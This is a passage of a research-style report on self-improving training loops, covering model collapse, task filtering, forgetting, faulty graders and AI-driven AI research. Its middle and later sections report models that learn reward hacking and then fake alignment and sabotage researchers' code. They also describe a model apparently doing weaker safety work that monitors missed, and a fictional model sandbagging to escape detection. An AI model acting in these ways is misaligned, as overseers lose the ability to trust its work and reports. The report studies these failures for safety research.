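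Models of different sizes started to decline at different levels of label accuracy. A 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also plays a part.

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model also labels problems for itself over several rounds, but it takes them from an existing pool and moves gradually from easy to harder ones. The share of correct labels rose over three rounds. So self-labelling doesn't have to get worse with repetition, and the way R-Zero chooses its problems probably accounts for much of its decline.

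### Is the grader or the supply of tasks to blame?

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question, which varied the data filter and the solver's reward separately. A model acted as both proposer, writing Python programs, and solver, predicting their outputs. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The researchers trained models with and without the filter, and rewarded the solver either for the true output or for agreement among its 16 answers. They then repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always have one clear output. Ranges in the table cover two ways of rewarding the proposer.

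| Task filter | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

The model improved with the filter on, even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, it collapsed in Python even when it was rewarded for predicting the true output. The proposer had started to write programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists a set, so the solver could no longer learn anything useful from the correct answer. Such programs can't exist in the artificial language, and there the solver stayed near its starting level when rewarded for predicting the true output.

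When the filter let through 5% of the programs it would normally reject, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy widened from 0.16 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Test accuracy held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so the problem was visible in the training records well before it affected test scores.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more for stability than designing rewards. Their results support this for the loops they ran, but clean tasks don't always keep training stable. Shafayat and colleagues' self-rewarding model collapsed even though its problems came from an existing set.

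Other self-generated loops also draw on something outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) bases its questions on an external search environment, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop. This resembles the offline advice to keep some outside data in the training data, but in these loops the outside material has to shape the tasks as well as the answers.

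### What happens over more rounds

Many reports of steady improvement cover five rounds or fewer. In *R-Diverse* (2026), which keeps R-Zero's problems more varied, a 4-billion-parameter model improved for five rounds, reaching 52.6, while ordinary R-Zero fell from 49.1 to 42.9. *MM-Zero* (2026), a loop for models that handle images, also reports gains through the fifth round.

Results look worse in longer runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy on a single attempt peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions among the eight fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Six methods, including R-Diverse and Absolute Zero, all improved, plateaued and then declined. So a code-checked loop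 that is stable for a few hundred updates may still decline later, although these runs used a different model from the original Absolute Zero experiments.

STaR, which fine-tunes on stored answers between rounds, was also among the six. The eventual decline is therefore not specific to online updates.

The researchers looked for a warning that doesn't require test problems. After each round, they train a small language model on the text that the loop has produced. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is the small model's average error per token in predicting the text $D$, the information gain of round $t$ is

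$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

where the small model has learned only from round $t-1$. If that model matched the previous round's distribution $P_{t-1}$ exactly, this would equal

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

The KL term measures how far the new text has moved from the old, and the entropy terms measure how much more varied it is. A value near zero means the loop is mostly repeating itself.

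In all six methods, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the accuracy from using the test answers to pick the best checkpoint. However, $C_t$ detects only repetition, so a loop that keeps generating new but faulty problems could still score well.

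Errors can also build up without any change to the weights. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and use them in later ones. Differences between repeated runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with one of the note-taking methods. Chance events early in a run changed the notes, which then affected later attempts.

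Task order mattered too. That method raised success by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order, which begins with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks. Some notes contained advice the agent couldn't follow, such as using a programming interface when it had only a browser. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

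The errors described so far affected the task that the model was training on. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reported that errors could also spread beyond that task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models.

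The model learned to cheat on tests, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When it worked on the code of the researchers' own project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general.

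Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Three remedies did work: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last method, inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model went on cheating. This suggests that the model had been learning something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to cheat on tests.

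Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, then tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and built programming environments with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes.

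All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. After training on documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. In the most misaligned runs, the average misalignment score across several tests was 4.0% to 6.4% with prompts and 5.7% to 12.8% with documents. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did 65% of the time in one run.

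The control runs make these numbers less striking. When the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes closed, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned, and the increase was clearer in the 32-billion-parameter version. The documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined prompts with documents, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

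The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalisable. The replication supports a more cautious claim, that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but how far it spreads depends on the model, what it has already learned about cheating and training details that nobody has yet identified.

### What the online loop adds

A fixed dataset can cause the same kind of spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found a similar effect after fine-tuning on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. These models learned from stored answers, without exploring or earning reward. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common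 remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

Broad misalignment therefore doesn't need an online loop. In an online loop, though, the model generates the first bad examples itself and then produces more of them, whereas their number in a fixed dataset stays the same throughout training. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, only about one batch in five would have contained any cheating at first, but by the end about 200 of the 256 answers in a batch would have been cheating.

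A loop can't reinforce an answer that the policy never writes, though, and the policy won't always discover a loophole. Qwen3-4B found its loophole without help, but MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model about the tricks in advance, and the GPT-OSS models failed to use tricks they had read about. The faults that do grow may also be harder to trace than bad examples in a dataset. For example, GPT-6 Astra's tendency to do weaker work on safety research increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not fully explain why.

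It is still unclear whether a bad example does more damage when the model wrote it and earned a reward for it. Askin and colleagues' distillation experiment suggests that the training method matters. A more direct test would be to save every answer from a run in which a model learned to cheat, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and compare how far the misbehaviour spread in the two models.

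## In what ways is learning online safer than learning from a fixed dataset?

Online training lets a model practice handling the situations its own mistakes create, and in most comparisons it damages the model's existing abilities less than offline training does. The model can also learn from its wrong answers, and a real environment can keep testing new answers throughout the run. Careful offline training can provide some of these benefits, especially the protection of existing abilities. All of these advantages shrink when the grader makes consistent mistakes.

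### Practice at recovering from mistakes

Errors can build up within a single answer as well as over many updates. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before large language models existed. Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying recordings of an expert. The recordings cover only the parts of the road where the expert drove, so once the program drifts towards the edge, it has no training for that situation and is more likely to make another mistake. A language model that learns by copying stored answers has the same problem. During training, it predicts each token from text in the dataset, but in use it predicts from text that it wrote itself, including any errors.

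An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell limits the damage. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task and $\epsilon$ the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets. The first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, and it can spoil up to $T$ steps, so

$$\text{extra mistakes} \le \epsilon T^2$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better limit for a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

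$$\text{extra mistakes} \le u\,\epsilon T$$

The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step. Each replacement saves at most $u$ times the chance that the learner errs at that step, and there are $T$ replacements.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the two limits are 100 and 1. The first allows every step to go wrong, so it is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also cite an example with an exact answer, in which each slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip puts them right. The expected number of mistakes is then

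$$\frac{T+1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

which is about 29 for the same values.

The better limit helps only if the expert could recover from the model's mistakes. If one wrong step ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two limits are then the same. For example, an agent can't undo deleting the only copy of a file, though a model that miscopies a number can go back and check it.

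In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method, the learner acts and the expert shows what it should have done in each situation it reached. The learner then trains again on those corrections and all the earlier data. They tested it on two video games, steering in Super Tux Kart and playing Super Mario Bros. Reinforcement learning also trains a model in the situations it reaches, but the model usually gets only a score at the end, with no expert to show the right step. The $u\epsilon T$ limit is therefore a reason to expect an advantage from online loops, but it doesn't guarantee one.

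The 2024 comparison of online and offline alignment supports the idea that corrections have to arrive at the right time. Tang and colleagues saved every answer from an online run, together with its preference labels, and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these data in their original order reproduced the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling made the result little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which was based on chatbot conversations, the result came much closer to that of the online run.

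### A teacher that marks the student's own work

On-policy distillation is the closest modern relative of DAgger. With $\hat y$ as an answer written by the student, one version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $\hat y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. If the student takes a wrong turn, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, which a stored answer by the teacher would not. The student also gets feedback on every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grader gives it one score for the whole answer.

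Developers don't always have a stronger teacher. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which doesn't require one. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with a stored worked solution in its prompt. The student answers without the solution and learns from the teacher's probabilities. A fixed set of examples can therefore support online training.

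The student still inherits the teacher's faults, as it did when a teacher trained on bad advice scored answers to harmless prompts. A teacher that differs from the original model may also make the student forget more. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives this result by assuming that forgetting follows KL divergence. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on two more problems in self-distillation, less varied answers and a "thinking collapse".

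### Keeping what the model already knew

Training on a new task can make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for safety because the lost abilities can include refusing harmful requests.

Two groups reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than fine-tuning on stored answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by lowering the scores on those benchmarks.

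*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on other tasks. Its fine-tuned models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, the first number is the change in percentage points on the task the model trained on, and the second is the average change on the other tasks, including two safety tests.

| Model and method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
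|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzles. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, it was 42.0%.

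Both groups tried to find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO and a version that learned only from correct answers preserved old abilities about equally well, while an offline method that used both good and bad answers caused roughly as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The likely cause is therefore that the model learns from its own current answers. These answers can be slightly out of date, just as a moderate synchronisation interval kept most of the performance gain. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a lot when all the answers came from the starting model.

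### Is staying close to the original model the reason?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that online training forgets less because it finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives the right answer in its usual wording 40% of the time and in a rare wording 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Keeping only the correct answers changes these proportions to 80% and 20%, which is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. If a stored dataset always used the rare wording, a model that copied it perfectly would also always be right, but its KL divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Online training often concentrates on the most common correct answer, but even a model that always used the usual wording would have a KL divergence of only 0.92 nats.

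In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and tracked how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers also calculated which correct labels for the digits would move the network least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so a fixed dataset can be the safer choice if its answers are close enough to what the model would already produce.

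Later evidence suggests that KL divergence is only a rough guide to forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each comparison had only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than its fine-tuned counterpart, even though it had moved further in KL. It still used 72.5% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 59.0% for the fine-tuned model. But they tested only one model and started reinforcement learning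 from the fine-tuned version, so they did not cleanly compare the two methods.

Joshi and colleagues object, more practically, that the fine-tuned models may have forgotten so much because of their training settings. They retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, the Llama model trained on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by 1.0 point but reduced the loss on the old tasks by 9.3 points. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then failed to reach the same score on the new task. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give a model more updates in each pass through the data.

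This would also explain why, in the earlier results, fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model caused severe forgetting, even though those answers are the closest possible training data by Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. Forgetting seems to depend on how hard training pushes the model as well as on what the data contain.

When Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for old and new abilities together, ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with SDFT on chemistry questions and tool use. On bar exam questions SDFT was clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, so part of the advantage of learning online is a larger margin for error in tuning. The training loss and the size of the weight changes did not indicate which runs were forgetting badly, so developers have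 to test old abilities whichever method they use.

The teacher matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that learned from a larger Qwen model's answers beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test, while a Gemma model that learned from the same teacher forgot much more.

Most of these experiments trained a model on one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row. Reinforcement learning with GRPO caused less forgetting than fine-tuning, but the loss was still substantial. With GRPO, average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 59.3%, measured just after the model had learned each one, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On eleven other benchmarks, the original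 model averaged 59.5, the GRPO model 53.1 and the fine-tuned model 44.9.

Luo and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty compares the old and new models on prompts from the current task, so it can miss changes in how the model handles earlier ones. They penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks instead. With this penalty, the model finished at 67.3% on the five tasks and 64.3 on the other benchmarks. An offline developer can take the simpler step of mixing in old examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of fine-tuning, that if a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from the old task, the best fit keeps a share $\lambda$ of the probability on the old behaviour.

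### Learning from wrong answers

An offline filter throws away the wrong answers it catches, whereas an online loop can use them as lessons in what not to do.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the correct answers in some runs and only the wrong ones in others. Learning from wrong answers alone raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt score on the MATH test to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, which used both. Learning only from correct answers improved the single-attempt score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, but the model fell behind its starting version once each got more than eight attempts per problem. The version that learned only from wrong answers stayed level with the starting model or ahead of it, even at 256 attempts.

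Rewarding an answer raises its logit and lowers those of all the alternatives, including other correct ones. Penalising an answer lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the three-answer example, A, B and C start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B is right. Penalising a sampled A changes their logits in proportion to −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so B gains the most even though the model never sampled it. This helps only if the model already gives a good alternative some probability. If C were more likely than B, penalising A would raise C more than B until the model sampled C and was penalised for it.

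Offline training can also use wrong answers, as DPO does. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reported an eightfold gain in efficiency from them. But *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random errors, and describes training a separate model to write plausible mistakes. An online loop gets the model's current mistakes without that extra step.

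### New evidence during the run

A test suite can check new answers the model writes during training, so each check can bring in outside information about the model's current mistakes. The checks on a stored dataset apply only to the answers in it. A learned reward model has less of this advantage. Tang and colleagues' preference model became less accurate as the policy's answers became less like those in its training comparisons.

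Even a program that checks answers can mislead the model if its errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and added known faults to a perfect grader. Random errors only slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the grader passed answers that were only close to correct, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

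In other runs the grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it, still reasoned mostly correctly and levelled off below their potential. When it was "python", they wrote code-like text, made up its output and fell to near-zero accuracy. The grader's initial error rate did not predict whether a run would plateau or collapse. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more mistakes but only caused a plateau.

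On tasks with no outside check, a model that both writes and judges the answers can raise its reward by judging more generously. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the end point "always-yes collapse", where the judge approves nearly everything and the writer has nothing left to learn from.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of majority-vote rewards. It found that the vote is often wrong on individual problems, but the errors pointed in different directions and mostly cancelled across a batch, while improvements that many problems shared added up. The training runs used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The cancellation should fail when many problems share the same error, or when training returns to the same problems until their errors accumulate. Shared errors appear to explain why Shafayat and colleagues' self-rewarding model began to decline during its first pass through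 the problems.

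## How well do forecasts based on the synthetic-data experience fit online loops?

Model collapse has been a poor basis for forecasts about online loops. Researchers studying collapse anticipated only one of the five main failures seen in these loops, and they got its cause wrong. Earlier researchers in reinforcement learning anticipated at least three. Sceptics still cite collapse to argue that self-improving AI will decay, while optimists can argue that developers avoided collapse and will handle later problems too. No one has fully tested either argument in the widest loop, where AI systems do AI research, because people still choose the goals and decide which results to keep.

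### Photocopies

Heusser (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that models trained on model output will decline the way copies of copies do, losing a little of the original each time, and cites model collapse as proof. At present, people tell a model when its output is wrong. Heusser accepts that a model could use other tools or write its own checks if those people left the loop, but thinks this would only bring back the same decline.

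The data processing inequality strengthens this case, because a model can't add knowledge of the task by checking its own work. Some real failures fit this description, such as the self-rewarding model that ended up answering 1 to every problem.

But Heusser's argument requires people to be the only source of outside information, and many online loops have other sources. When Python runs a program that a model wrote, for example, the output doesn't depend on what the model predicted. A loop with a grader also differs from a photocopier because the grader can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

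Heusser also argues that each generation of models costs more to train and improves less. That could be true whether or not models collapse.

### Microphone feedback

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. This comparison suits online loops better than photocopying does. The sound grows or fades depending on whether each trip around the loop makes it louder or quieter, just as a flaw in a model grows or fades depending on whether its multiplier $a$ is above or below 1. The pitch that the system amplifies most becomes a howl that drowns out the others. Rewards narrow a model's answers in much the same way, by selection, whereas photocopying resembles random drift.

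Salvaggio expects the tasks in a closed loop to converge, and results from loops that write their own tasks support this. When researchers ran six self-training methods for many rounds, each loop's text became repetitive and accuracy later fell. Salvaggio thinks variety is possible but requires something quite different from leaving agents to work on automatically graded tasks.

The comparison holds only if nothing outside the loop changes what it amplifies. But a developer can stop training early, add new problems or repair the grader, just as a sound engineer can turn down the volume or move the microphone. Cursor repaired its grader when it began counting Composer's invalid tool calls as failures.

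### "We avoided collapse"

Optimists argue that developers avoided the collapse researchers warned of and will manage later problems in the same way. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, the staff of an imaginary company called OpenBrain have a similar attitude. They believe that their alignment techniques work well enough in practice and that the burden of proof is therefore on the critics.

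Developers have good reason to fix most failures, because those failures make their models work worse. Model collapse raised measurable error, and the remedies, keeping old data and filtering new data, were useful anyway. Composer's faults also showed up in measurements within hours, and its developer had a commercial reason to fix them.

The inference from collapse to the next problem holds only if that problem is also easy to notice and fix. Flattery was hard to notice because users liked it and their ratings made the model look better. OpenAI's monitors also mostly did not detect GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research. The avoidance of collapse is also little evidence of how developers will act when a remedy makes their models less useful or slows them down.

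One success is weak evidence. Suppose every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After one success in one attempt, a standard calculation gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, that the next attempt will succeed. Justifying more confidence than that requires showing that the next problem resembles model collapse.

### Who predicted the failures?

The clearest early warning was about reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) described a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning the room or by closing its eyes. The example came from reasoning about reinforcement learning, years before developers trained language models this way. A coding model that replaces its tests has the same fault.

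The same paper warned about feedback loops inside a reward. If software shows popular advertisements in larger type, a brief rise in an advertisement's popularity can make it permanently dominant. A majority-vote reward works the same way, because rewarding the most common answer makes it more common. Another warning came from *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo et al., 2019), which found that image classifiers trained on their own predicted labels overfitted to the wrong ones.

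Researchers in reinforcement learning also knew about the loss of variety. Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an entropy bonus to stop policies from settling too early on a poor strategy, and credited the idea to work from 1991. The first model-collapse paper, from 2023, also predicted less variety, but attributed this to chance losses in copying rather than selection by a reward.

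The spread of cheating to unrelated misbehaviour is the best example of stored data teaching us about online loops. Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code made a model misbehave more generally, nine months before MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar in reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues had asked other researchers beforehand how surprising various results would be, and the respondents rated the actual result highly surprising. Few people seem to have expected the offline result, but it was then a useful guide to the online one. Denison and colleagues had already provided another guide in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), where they found that models rewarded for simple kinds of gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward.

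The closest forecast of quiet underperformance is in *AI 2027*. In the scenario's September 2027, a model called Agent-4 deliberately does worse on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the alignment problem. Its overseers become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its results on some alignment tasks. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra's weaker safety work about 13 months before the date in the scenario.

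Agent-4 and Astra behaved similarly, but apparently for different reasons. Agent-4's goal is to avoid detection and design a successor that shares its aims, whereas OpenAI found no sign that Astra had a strategy to obstruct safety research.

| Failure | Earlier warning | Where the warning came from | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Reinforcement-learning theory | Closely |
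| Loss of variety | Mnih and colleagues, 2016 | Reinforcement-learning practice | Closely |
| Loss of variety | Shumailov and colleagues, 2023 | Model collapse | Right symptom, wrong cause |
| The same answer to every problem | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Theory of feedback loops | Closely |
| The same answer to every problem | Arazo and colleagues, 2019 | Classifiers that label their own data | Partly, since the classifiers did not stop solving the task |
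| Spread to unrelated misbehaviour | Denison and colleagues, 2024 | Reinforcement-learning experiments | Partly |
| Spread to unrelated misbehaviour | Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuning on stored bad examples | Closely, though the online effect varies by model |
| Quiet underperformance | *AI 2027*, 2025 | A scenario about scheming models | Similar behaviour, different apparent motive |

### Improvements that sceptics did not expect

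Sceptics were right about one important case, self-correction without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning this way, and sometimes made it worse. In a survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all newer systems base their criticism on an outside signal, such as running code or looking up a source. This has made the systems more reliable, though less autonomous. Papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

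Other doubts held up less well. Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning added no new solutions, but experiments in 2026 showed that it can. Self-labelling by majority vote roughly doubled one model's accuracy on contest problems before the collapse, which is better than a theory of pure copying would suggest. Huang, Block and colleagues had given a reason to expect such gains in their 2024 theory of sharpening. In 2010, Ross and colleagues had explained why a learner should benefit from practising in the situations its own mistakes create.

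The largest surprise was the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Outside evaluators later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Greenblatt wasn't reasoning from model collapse, so his error isn't specific evidence against that analogy, but it does show that well-informed forecasters can be too cautious as well as too alarmed.

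### Why the record can mislead

These five failures are on the list because they happened. A fair test would start with all the warnings people gave in 2016 or 2023 and count how many came true. Without the full set of warnings, a theory that predicted every possible failure would look as good as one that predicted only the failures that occurred. Reward hacking is also a broad idea, and Amodei and colleagues did not forecast which systems would do it, when, or how often.

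Five cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Even in a random sample, three successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. These cases are neither a random sample nor independent. A model that gives the same answer to every problem, for example, has both hacked its reward and lost variety, so one good theory is counted as more than one success.

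A useful warning can also look wrong later if developers heed it and avoid the method. This may apply to model collapse, but it is hard to say how much. Many developers would have kept their old data and filtered their new data anyway, because it made their models better.

### How much AI research AI systems now do

In the widest loop, AI systems help build the next AI system. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe how far this had gone by June 2026. They distinguish between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and there is much stronger evidence that AI systems can do the first.

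In one test, the model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't carry over to real training runs.)

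In another project, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

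Choosing the next step is harder to measure. Favaro and Clark's colleagues found 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged all the comparisons, so a weakness it shared with the models it was judging could have affected the results.

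Salvaggio describes a less favourable test, in which agents received research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The two sets of findings are compatible, because agents do well when a fixed score shows whether they are making progress but badly when they have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

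Even so, AI systems have begun to lead some projects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. The company means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

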